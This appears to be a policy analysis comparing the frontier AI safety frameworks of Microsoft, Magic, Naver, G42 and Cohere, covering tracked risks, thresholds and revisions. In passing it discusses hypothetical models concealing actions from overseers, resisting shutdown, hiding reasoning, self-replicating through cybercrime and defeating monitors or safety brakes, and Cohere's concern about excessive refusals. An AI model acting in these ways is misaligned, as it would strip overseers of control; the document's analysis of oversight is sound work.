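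## Microsoft: from three tracked capabilities to five

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out in February 2025, around the same time as Meta's and Amazon's. It tracks three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's list is similar, but its third domain covers only automated AI research, while Microsoft's advanced autonomy covers any expert-level task a model can complete alone. A year later Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, without setting a threshold for either.

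### What gets onto the list

Microsoft tracks a capability if it could emerge "over the short-to-medium term" and could threaten national security or public safety at scale. It leaves longer-term and more speculative capabilities to researchers inside and outside the company. Its wider AI governance programme handles harms that depend heavily on how people use a model, or on laws and norms that differ between regions.

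That programme reviews "sensitive uses", which Microsoft described in its April 2025 response to the G7 questionnaire as uses that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI of these uses and take extra steps. They submitted more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). So a harm missing from the framework may still get a serious review, but the published criteria only determine which products need a review and don't cover what would make a product fail.

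Microsoft's filter is clearer than Amazon's selection rule, but Microsoft never shows how it applied the filter. It doesn't say how many years the short to medium term covers or name any risk it excluded. It says internal and external experts advised on the list, but not what they advised.

It is especially hard to tell how Microsoft applied the condition about timing. At the top level of advanced autonomy, a model fully automates AI research, which in February 2025 was surely at least as speculative as mass manipulation, and OpenAI had already published a scale for persuasion in 2023. Microsoft may have left out manipulation because it depends on context, and loss of control because it seemed too distant, but both explanations are guesses.

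Microsoft also doesn't explain why advanced autonomy is dangerous. Its definitions for weapons and cyberattacks describe someone who wants to do harm and gets "significant capability uplift" from a model, but its definition of advanced autonomy describes only a model that is very good at its work. Google and Amazon at least argued that automated research could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner.

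### Screening with general benchmarks

Microsoft does not test every model for the tracked capabilities. It first looks for "leading indicators", which are high scores on general benchmarks in six areas:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft screens models with ordinary tests because a model with poor scientific reasoning is unlikely to help anyone design a new weapon, so these tests can rule out many models with little effort. It uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because a test that every strong model passes can't show a big improvement. The benchmark must also measure an advanced general ability, not an application such as predicting financial markets, and have enough questions to allow for randomness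 in a model's answers. Microsoft runs the screening during and after pre-training and before deployment, then repeats it at least every six months.

Only models that show "frontier capabilities" go on to a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined these as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six areas, or better performance than the frontier in most of them. In this assessment, testers try to elicit the model's best performance on each tracked capability. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, using resources comparable to those of a realistic attacker. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already get, including from open-weight models, so Microsoft's baseline shifts with what is available, as Meta's did. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability.

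Screening makes sense for a company that builds many models for speed and low cost. But the 2025 definition of frontier capabilities is relative to rival models, as in Meta's 2025 framework, so a model that only matched the best existing one would not be assessed further. The screening also relies on dangerous abilities coming with general ones. A small model trained heavily on virology could do badly at mathematics and still help someone make a virus. Microsoft plans to move towards screening directly for the tracked capabilities as tests for them improve, which would address both problems.

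### The four levels of advanced autonomy

| Level | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Complete a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
| Medium | Complete software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but with human help when complex errors occur or conditions change | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules |
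| High | Complete a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and correct complex errors, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up | Further review and safeguards, with the tightest security |

Microsoft cannot deploy a model rated high or critical until safeguards bring the rating down to medium or low. If it cannot reduce a risk enough, it pauses development and deployment. Senior executives make the final decision based on a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh any remaining risk.

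Amazon's only threshold for AI research roughly matches Microsoft's critical level. Microsoft would act much earlier, when a model could do several days of work but was far from replacing a research team.

It is less clear what Microsoft would do at that point. Suppose a coding model is rated high because it can work alone for three days and recover from its own mistakes. Microsoft could train a model to refuse dangerous questions about biological weapons, but refusals are little use here because customers want to buy those three days of unsupervised work. Microsoft could limit which systems the model can reach, or require a person to approve important actions. Its assessors may take such controls into account, but the four levels describe only what a model can do, so it is hard to see how a control would lower a high rating to medium.

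### The February 2026 version

The second version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the two added capabilities as a model's ability to undermine human control and its ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".

A change log at the end describes the new version as a "One year update following finalization of the EU Code of Practice", and the same sentence names New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The two new capabilities are the first item in the list of changes that follows. The table shows the main differences between the versions, including two that the log does not specifically mention:

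| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it optimises for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and those it fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's computing |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
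| Discussion of improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | In a footnote | None |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

As at Meta, Microsoft's list of tracked capabilities grew while some of its duties became lighter. Microsoft says it changed the schedules to match regulation and emerging industry standards, and both changes made the required work less frequent.

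Removing the definition of frontier capabilities matters more, because a model must still show them before it gets a deeper assessment. The old definition was flawed, but outsiders could compare a model's scores with it. Now only Microsoft knows what result would trigger further testing. The log covers the deletion only under edits "for clarity and transparency", although it made the trigger less clear.

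In the same version that added loss of control, Microsoft also dropped a sentence about using automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Microsoft may still use such monitoring, which is one of the more obvious safeguards against a model that deceives its overseers.

### Tracking a risk without a threshold

The original three capabilities each have a table of four levels. The two new ones, loss of control and harmful manipulation, each have a short paragraph, and the wording is almost identical. For both, Microsoft says it is "studying and progressing methods" to address the risk, and is researching how to evaluate models before deployment and what level of risk to accept. For manipulation, it also says it bans customers from using its generative AI services to deliberately misinform or manipulate people.

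According to the main text, Microsoft rates a model on every tracked capability using the thresholds in the appendix, but the appendix has no thresholds for these two capabilities. Suppose a test found that a new model concealed its actions from its overseers in one run out of five. Microsoft would have no way under the framework to decide whether that result is medium, which allows deployment, or high, which does not. Its general promise to pause when it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk still applies, but without a threshold it is unclear what would be sufficient.

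The screening does not fit the new capabilities well either. Microsoft kept the same six areas, and none of them covers deception or persuasion. Autonomy and planning are reasonable early signs of a risk to human control, since a model that can't plan is unlikely to escape supervision. But a model could become much more persuasive without improving sharply in any of the six areas.

There is a good case for listing the risks anyway. Microsoft says it carries out risk modelling for each tracked capability, identifying the most important scenarios, how severe and likely they are, and which technical obstacles a model would have to overcome. That commitment now covers loss of control and manipulation, so outsiders can ask what the modelling found. Admitting that a threshold is missing is also better than inventing one, as xAI's 50% limit for dishonesty showed. Microsoft was not unusual in lacking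 answers, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were mostly open research directions.

The research has no deadline, though, and other companies' frameworks already covered manipulation or loss of control. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months before Microsoft's update. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's, has risk tiers for both manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft could have adopted a provisional threshold and revised it later, as it expects to revise the rest of the framework.

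The Seoul promise to set thresholds for severe risks supports the same conclusion, since Microsoft lists only capabilities that it believes could threaten national security or public safety at scale. It is hard to argue that a risk on that list is not severe enough to need a threshold.

Microsoft lists its two additions among its "tracked high-risk capabilities", so a reader who stopped at the list would assume that Microsoft could rate a model on all five. In practice, the two additions have much the same status as the risks Meta calls "emerging" areas. Meta's label is more accurate because Meta says openly that these risks do not affect a model's rating.

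### Did Microsoft's own process add them?

Microsoft's 2026 text describes more fully how the company finds new risks. It uses open-ended red teaming, research, horizon scanning (watching for early signs of new developments), talks with outside experts, literature reviews and incident monitoring. Microsoft assesses how severe and how likely each new risk is, and uses the framework to manage any that threaten national security or public safety at scale.

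In the 2025 version, Microsoft described only an ongoing assessment of severity and likelihood, with the "highest-priority risks" then going into the framework. Microsoft has dropped the phrase "highest-priority risks", so a serious risk no longer needs to outrank other serious risks to be included. It has also dropped its promise to revisit the list frequently.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero for looking for unknown risks. Two months later, Microsoft improved its description of how it looks for such risks by including the open-ended red teaming that Stelling and colleagues had wanted. An open-ended search could have turned up almost any risk, such as attacks with drones, but Microsoft added exactly the two that the EU Code requires and its own list lacked. It has published no estimate of how severe or likely either risk is.

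Microsoft does offer a reason for listing loss of control that is based on the risk itself. It argues in its transparency report that models able to plan, use tools and act over many steps can make it harder to keep effective control, and presents the updated framework as part of its response. AI agents were also becoming more common in its products. Agents, computer use or autonomy featured in more than 30% of the sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026. Microsoft's own process could well have led it to list loss of control without any change in the law.

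This explanation works much less well for manipulation. In the 2026 framework, Microsoft says that risks from persuasion "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts". Microsoft says it sends risks to the wider programme because they depend on context. It has handled a closely related problem there through a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which aims to stop users becoming emotionally entangled with chatbots. By Microsoft's own criterion, manipulation arguably belongs in the wider programme too, and Microsoft doesn't explain in the framework why manipulation is now in both.

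The law is therefore the better explanation for the two additions taken together. The change log points to it, and Microsoft later wrote that it had updated the framework to align with emerging regulatory requirements and reflect internal and external feedback. It added that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If the search had uncovered two new threats to public safety, Microsoft would presumably have started doing something differently. It may already have been working on both risks. In that case, the update had some value because it made existing work public, but adding the risks to the list did not change how Microsoft operated.

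### MAI-Thinking-1 and the legal trigger

The framework's effect depends heavily on which models it covers, as Microsoft's main reasoning model shows. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, published the model's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), in June. The report says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release", and the passage gives no reason.

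The model may have fallen below the legal thresholds for training compute. It has about 35 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on roughly 33.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. EU law presumes a systemic risk above 10^25, and California's threshold is 10^26. This is only a possible explanation, because the estimate leaves out later reinforcement learning, which could have pushed the total above the EU threshold.

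MAI-Thinking-1 would probably not have reached the deeper assessment. It scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0%, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft AI says the model "does not lead the field". Skipping the dangerous-capability tests may therefore have been consistent with the framework, although a model can trail its rivals and still be useful to someone planning an attack.

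One of the safety tests that Microsoft did report compares how well MAI-Thinking-1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 handle sensitive requests, including requests about CBRN weapons, while still answering harmless ones. This measures whether the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them. In another exercise, Microsoft's internal testers ran more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios in 25 policy categories but left out agents' use of tools, where a problem with control would be most likely to appear. Microsoft may have covered this elsewhere, since its transparency report lists agentic risks among its focuses for the model, which went into public preview in August.

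### No third version yet

Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer framework, and its transparency report still links to the February 2026 version. In September it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes the code as barring the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code is directly relevant to loss of control, but it is separate from the framework and does not set the missing threshold.

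By December, Microsoft was writing about loss of control in much stronger terms. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) refers to "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and says that "once-hypothetical risks are now concrete". These incidents happened after Microsoft listed loss of control in February, so they cannot explain that decision, but they make the lack of a threshold harder to justify. The paper calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. It also proposes a "safety brake" outside the model that could pause, isolate or shut down a high-consequence system.

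Based on that proposal, Microsoft could rate a model as critical if it got round such a brake in testing, much as Meta tests whether a model can defeat its monitors. Microsoft has committed to discussing improvements to the framework at least every twelve months, so the next discussion is due by February 2027.

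## Magic, Naver and G42: smaller developers adapting the common list

Magic and Naver published their frameworks in the summer of 2024, and G42 followed in February 2025. All three changed the usual list of risks. Magic lists four risks and puts biological weapons last. Naver uses two broad categories, loss of control and misuse, as xAI did later. G42 lists only biological threats and cyberattacks. Magic and G42 also postpone most of their testing until their models come close to the best available.

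### Magic's four threat models

Magic, a San Francisco start-up, is building an AI software engineer. It had raised more than $100 million, according to Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”*. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes its goal as automating AI research and code generation.

Its AGI Readiness Policy (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) covers "threat models", by which Magic means ways that AI systems could cause a major catastrophe in the near future. Stelling and colleagues reproduce the threshold for each:

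| Threat model | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure; get at a major government's classified information; or give a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
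| AI research | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, or replace senior machine-learning researchers |
| Autonomous replication | Keep itself running through cybercrime, and pay for any number of copies of itself, if given its own weights and told to do so |
| Biological weapons | Help a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert make a new biological threat |

The cyberattack threshold is unusually concrete because it specifies the attacker's budget and time limit. The replication threshold is also easier to test than most versions of loss of control, because Magic only has to test whether a model could copy itself when told to, not whether it would do so without being told to. In 2026, Meta was still not ready to rate its models on a similar risk.

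Magic bases its list on its "current understanding" and compares the list with the risks in the White House's 2023 executive order on AI. The passage it quotes from the order mentions biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. This supports three of Magic's four threat models, but not the fourth, AI research. Magic also puts biological weapons last and calls them only "potentially" a concern, although the order puts them first.

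Magic explains in its threshold why it included AI research. A model with this ability might help other dangerous capabilities spread or improve, the same indirect danger that Google had described. If Sequoia describes the company's goal correctly, Magic had listed as a catastrophic risk the ability it was trying to build. It deserves some credit for that, especially since xAI later treated the same ability as a selling point.

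### A coding score as the trigger

Magic did not promise to test for any of these abilities straight away. It first looks at a model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from competitive programming websites. If a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. Magic also uses private software engineering benchmarks as a second trigger, but does not describe them.

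Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, scored 48.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.4%, and the open model DeepSeekCoder-V2 scored 38.1%. Magic therefore set its trigger just above the best score anyone else had reached, because it wanted to know when its own models might become more dangerous than any publicly available. Until then, an attacker could presumably do at least as well with another developer's model.

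Magic says it is waiting because it prefers commitments based on the latest models and threat analysis to "speculations". Cost is probably a large part of the reason too. Amazon's uplift study for Nova 2.0 Lite had nearly 800 participants, and a start-up that paid for a similar study would learn very little if its model were obviously weak. According to METR, several companies without frontier models have chosen this kind of deferral. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* offers them a template, with cheap tests first and thorough ones later.

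Magic deferred both designing and running the tests, so a model could easily have passed the trigger before they were ready. But Magic also promised to halt further development if that happened, which gives it a strong incentive to start early. Its engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately when a model passes the trigger, and the board receives the scores every quarter.

The choice of LiveCodeBench seems arbitrary to Stelling and colleagues, because Magic never connects it to the four threats. This criticism is only partly fair, since programming skill is clearly relevant to cyberattacks and AI research, and a model would need it to replicate itself. It has little to do with biology, and a model could know a lot of virology while doing badly in programming contests. But Magic trains its models to write code, so they would probably pass the coding trigger long before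 they could help someone make a pathogen.

The number is imprecise because Magic compared models' scores on problems from different periods. To avoid problems a model might have seen in training, it used only those published after the model's estimated knowledge cut-off. That meant two months of problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and thirteen months for one version of GPT-4 Turbo. If the problems in one period were harder, a gap of 1.2 percentage points could disappear.

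A fixed numerical trigger also becomes stricter as rivals improve, since a model that exceeds it may no longer be ahead of anyone. Magic may raise its trigger if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, but only with the board's approval and advice from outside experts. This is better than the relative standards that Meta and Microsoft used in 2025, because Magic has to justify the change first, while those standards loosened automatically whenever a competitor released a stronger model.

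Magic does not appear to have revised its policy. In December 2025, both METR and Stelling and colleagues still quoted the text with the scores from 2024, in which Magic promises to publish its full set of safeguards later. Perhaps none of its models ever passed the trigger. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the quarterly reports go to the board.

### Naver's two categories

Naver, whose services include search and shopping, develops HyperCLOVA X, a family of Korean-centred language models. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described Naver's June 2024 framework as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

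Naver (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which it says goes far beyond the effects of present-day automation. It defines misuse as using AI to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise using it against its original purpose. Naver's only reason for choosing these categories is that they cover the harms "that many people voice concern over". This is a weak reason, as is xAI's later, similar appeal to public concern.

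Naver handles the two categories separately. For loss of control, it aims to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. It suggests using the amount of computing as a rough measure of performance. Google had used the same two figures a month earlier, but applied them to all its domains. Naver says the assessment examines whether the risk grows as AI systems advance, but it doesn't name a test or a result that would make it act.

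It is also unclear which models the schedule covers. Naver divides AI into three levels:

| Level | What it covers | How often Naver assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Hyperscale systems | No schedule |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist now or will arrive in the next few years | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase in performance |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided |

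In a blog post two months later, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model and also the world's third hyperscale model. The framework calls for quarterly assessments of frontier models, but none for a model classed only as hyperscale. Naver probably meant for HyperCLOVA X to be assessed quarterly, since it says the evaluation will focus on frontier AI, but it never says which of its models belong at that level.

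For misuse, Naver asks whether a system has a general or special purpose and how badly it needs safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Wait until further safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Naver's only example of a special use is making biochemical weapons. Restricting access makes sense for systems that are useful to a few specialists but dangerous to everyone else, and Naver says it will also keep these abilities out of its general products. But it gives no threshold for a "high" need. Its teams are supposed to jointly estimate the probability of each risk.

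Neither description mentions cyberattacks, although the catch-all part of misuse could cover them. Naver knew about the risk, since cyberattacks were one of seven kinds of harm that participants looked for in its April 2024 red-teaming contest, along with disinformation and bias.

### The argument from Korean circumstances

Naver's most distinctive argument is that cultural and geopolitical circumstances affect an AI system's safety as well as its performance. It therefore wants developers to train and evaluate models with local data. It has applied three Korean datasets on sensitive questions and social bias (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ) to HyperCLOVA X. It also proposes to develop benchmarks for culture-specific risks and to work with other countries on safe "sovereign AI", meaning models that reflect each country's language and society.

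This is a good argument about bias, since an American test of stereotypes will miss many Korean ones, but it has very little to do with the two categories on Naver's list. Biological weapons and AI systems that disempower humanity are as dangerous in Korea as anywhere else. Naver could have argued that safeguards developed mainly in English may fail in Korean, so developers should test refusals of dangerous requests in both languages. Because it did not, its regional argument supports its wider safety work but doesn't explain its choice of severe risks.

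### What Naver removed in 2026

Naver (2026) replaced the framework with version 2.0 on 7 July and now calls the original a beta. The new list has nine categories, one for each pairing of three groups with three values. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

Naver says it built these categories on the misuse risks in the old version. It does not explain why the new version omits the other half, loss of control. The new version also drops the quarterly assessments and the example of biochemical weapons. Meta and Microsoft both added loss of control to their lists in the same year.

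Naver gives three reasons for the new approach. It is building AI into its existing services, and the same model can pose different risks depending on where it is used. Those services increasingly combine several models, including some from outside the company. And South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar explanation from Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy. He said the problem had grown from making a single model safe to designing services for tens of millions of people.

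These are good reasons to assess services, but not to stop assessing models for loss of control. A company that only used other developers' models could argue that those developers should do that work, but Naver still develops its own. It is also introducing agents, such as one for shopping, that act on their own within limits the user sets. Naver accepts that this will change the risks and says it will examine any it needs to define.

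Naver has also changed how it sets the level of scrutiny, which now depends on whether a service falls in an area where the AI Basic Act recognises "high-impact" AI, how widely people will use it, and how much it could affect them. Naver requires an impact assessment before launch only if the service is in one of those areas and could have a large effect. For other services, it chooses safeguards to suit each one. The new matrix omits the one box in the 2024 version where Naver would not deploy a system at all, although Naver still uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards.

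Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and Lee reports that the company used its new review process on AI Tab, a recent product, from design to launch. But version 2.0 resembles Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses more than Microsoft's frontier framework. Little, if anything, in it would meet the Seoul promise to set thresholds for severe risks.

### G42 and its two advisers

G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February 2025. G42's summary page lists biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, with autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions".

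G42 explains this order in passages that Stelling and colleagues reproduce. It first identified biological risks, cybersecurity and "autonomous operations in specialized fields" through its own risk analysis, with advice from outside experts. It then refined the list with METR and SaferAI, dropping autonomous operations and prioritizing capabilities by their potential impact and how feasible they were to measure and monitor.

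G42 defines autonomous operation as a system making unsupervised decisions with critical implications, particularly in healthcare or defence. This differs from loss of control as Meta or xAI use the term, because a hospital system that worked as its designers intended would still count. The impact of autonomous operation could be large, so it probably failed on measurement. The consequences depend heavily on the hospital or army using the system, and testing the model alone would reveal only part of the risk. G42 does not state this reason. Advanced manipulation, which it defines as influencing people's behaviour or decisions on a large scale, was not among the examples from its first analysis.

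G42 says in its press release that its framework has thresholds for assessing biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks". But the framework has no threshold for the last of these, and G42 says there only that it may add one.

A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a weapon, or help to design new weapons that would do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful cyberattacks that cause critical damage. Reaching either threshold requires stronger safeguards and security. G42 must restrict deployment if it can't provide the safeguards, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't provide the security.

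### Borrowing another company's clearance

G42 starts with simple tests, such as public benchmarks of biology and hacking. If its model does worse on the relevant tests than an outside model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. It runs in-depth evaluations only if these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The in-depth evaluations could include comparing the model's answers about biological weapons with experts' answers and, more ambitiously, watching people do safe laboratory work with and without the model's help.

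This is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save money, and it is more closely tied to the listed risks than Magic's coding score. But it depends on the quality of other companies' evaluations, and in the passage METR quotes, G42 does not say whose it would accept. Amazon judged Nova Premier to be below its weapons threshold despite mixed findings from its outside testers. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP-Bio, which G42 also uses. If G42 relied on Amazon's judgement, a G42 model that scored 83% could avoid closer study as long as it also trailed Nova Premier on the other benchmarks.

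G42 also adapted its tests to the models it builds. It says it may test models designed for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. Naver's regional argument lacked this practical step. Besides chatbots, G42 plans to evaluate models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules, though it admits that there is less research on how to assess these models or reduce their risks.

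G42's work also covers risks outside its list. One of its safeguard levels is meant to stop a determined person from getting advice on any CBRN weapon, and the level's description also mentions fraud and misinformation campaigns. Fast Company Middle East reported that G42 had introduced a leaderboard to measure models' risks in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. So G42 was measuring chemical risk and planning safeguards against it, but had not set a separate threshold for it.

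G42 credits METR and SaferAI by name, which lets outsiders see who influenced its list. SaferAI's help in refining the list also created a conflict of interest, because SaferAI later published the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, in which G42 came third of twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and they criticise G42 for leaving out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research without adequate reasons.

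G42 has a clearer procedure for expanding its list than most companies. Its regular reviews are meant to consider near misses at G42 or elsewhere, recommendations from outside experts and changes in industry standards. They include an annual review by third parties, and a governance board led by Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, oversees the framework, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported. In May 2026, fifteen months after publication, G42's website still presented the framework without mentioning a revision, and there is no sign that the company has added either of the two possible domains.

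### Whether they argued for their changes

| Framework | Main differences from the usual list | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, 2024 | Biological weapons last and only "potentially" a concern; no other CBRN weapons | None |
| Naver, 2024 | Loss of control first; cyberattacks not named | None beyond public concern |
| Naver, 2026 | No loss of control or named weapons; discrimination added | A focus on services, use of several models, and Korean law |
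| G42, 2025 | Only biological threats and cyberattacks | Potential impact and feasibility of measurement |

Of the three, only G42 argued for a shorter list. Like Meta's, its argument is incomplete, because G42 gives criteria without showing which of them an omitted risk failed. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25% for justifying its exclusions, which is low but higher than Meta's 10% and Magic's zero.

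Magic could have explained in one sentence that a company training models to write code has an obvious reason to worry about cyberattacks before biology, which makes its silence harder to excuse. Naver wrote much more about its change of direction in 2026, but only about what it added. Version 2.0 gives no indication that Naver had ever assessed the risk of losing control.

Magic and G42 both deferred their tests, but listing a risk meant more immediate work for G42. Magic could name four threats without running dangerous-capability tests for any of them until a model passed the coding trigger. G42 had to run at least some benchmarks in every domain it listed, which may be why it asked how feasible each risk was to measure and why its list is half as long.

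## Cohere and NVIDIA: frameworks built on a different idea of risk

Magic, Naver and G42 mostly rearranged or shortened the usual list of risks. Cohere and NVIDIA differ from the other signatories more fundamentally, over how far anyone can judge a model's danger without knowing what people will use it for. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, judges risk mainly by the setting in which a model is used and sets no threshold for weapons or loss of control. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models, scores each model partly on its intended use and lists large-scale discrimination alongside nuclear weapons.

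### The harms Cohere puts first

Cohere (2025) published its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Cohere prioritises the risks that matter most to its business customers, who want a model to be safe, meaning it does not produce harmful outputs, and secure, meaning nobody can break into the systems and data around it.

Cohere divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business, and gives four examples:

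| Harm | Example | Malicious? | Likelihood in a business | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | No | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's own developers | No | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for such stories | Yes | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Yes | Low | High to very high |

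The two most likely harms are both accidents. A biased summary could keep an applicant from getting a job, and the same bias across many applications could harm a whole group of people. A coding assistant could introduce a flaw that later gives an attacker access to the company's data. Neither example could have come from Meta's 2025 framework, which considered only deliberate attackers.

Cohere also treats excessive caution as a possible harm. If a model refused to summarise CVs in other languages more often than those in English, it would put applicants who wrote in those other languages at a disadvantage. Cohere therefore tests its models in the languages its customers work in, and lets customers choose between stricter and looser safety settings.

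Cohere considers a model ready for release if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with earlier versions, and calls this its bright line. Its chief scientist makes the final decision.

This rule works reasonably well for bias, where a new model should be no worse than the last, but badly for dangerous abilities. A model that has become much better at writing malware has not regressed, and the change would probably look like progress on a coding test. Cohere promises to fix any regression before launch, but METR does not count it among the nine companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting a deployment.

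### The argument for judging risk in context

Cohere mainly argues that people almost never use a model by itself. They use it through a product, and the harm it can do depends on who has access and what data the product connects to. A bank and a consumer app might use the same model. The bank's employees log in under their own names, follow the bank's rules and ask about company policies, while the app's users are anonymous and can ask about anything. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result for both, although the risks are very different. The test also wouldn't show a personnel department whether the model's summaries were fair to applicants.

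Cohere's second argument is about evidence. In the post that introduced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks", and committed to focusing on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". The framework describes setting thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, as one approach in the industry. Cohere accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration, but argues that studies of their likelihood often lack a clear theory of how the harm would happen or a developed method for testing it.

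It criticizes research on biological weapons for examining whether a model gives people information while ignoring the other steps between information and an attack. It also criticizes the research for not systematically comparing models with other sources, such as the internet.

Together, these arguments make a serious case. A company has limited staff for safety work, and discrimination in hiring is already happening. If the company can't tell whether a test for biological risk measures anything, it may do more good by checking its CV summaries for bias.

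Cohere's argument about evidence was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. METR notes that Anthropic used uplift trials to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Amazon's uplift study later found that even Nova 2.0 Lite helped with planning a radiological attack, and Cohere had named radiological weapons among the risks that others speculate about. The study does not show that an attack is likely, but by Cohere's own standard it measures part of the risk.

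Even with better studies, Cohere's standard of observed harm would exclude catastrophic risks until a catastrophe occurred. A more useful test is whether a risk can be measured. Cohere could have applied that test to hacking ability, which other developers were already measuring.

### When a model leaves the business setting

The main objection to Cohere's argument is that people may use a general-purpose model outside the settings its developer expects. Cohere rates malware as unlikely because businesses usually control what their staff may do with company systems. Without those controls, the reason for that rating no longer applies, and the severity rating is still high to very high. The typical customer is also the wrong person to consider for a catastrophic risk, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least supervised copy of a model rather than ask through an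 employer's system.

Cohere partly anticipates this. It says the same models would have "a different risk profile" in a consumer chatbot, but does not work out what that profile would be. It lists unexpected patterns of use after release as a risk, and its measures at that stage include filters, human review and analysis of customer feedback. Where it can see how people use a model, it watches for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that abuse it. It also restricts access to unreleased weights, which makes it harder to steal a model and use it in another setting.

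These answers are weakest for private deployments, one of the options Cohere promotes most. A customer can run the model on its own servers, where Cohere has no access to the customer's data. Cohere says it makes sure these customers understand that they are responsible for monitoring. That may be enough for a bank, which has regulators and a security department, but it depends on the customer being honest and competent.

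None of the answers works well for an open model. Cohere advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source". Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without an employer's rules or Cohere's monitoring. Because the framework assesses risk by context, it would have to cover every context, including those Cohere expects to be rare, which would make it much more like the capability assessments Cohere criticises.

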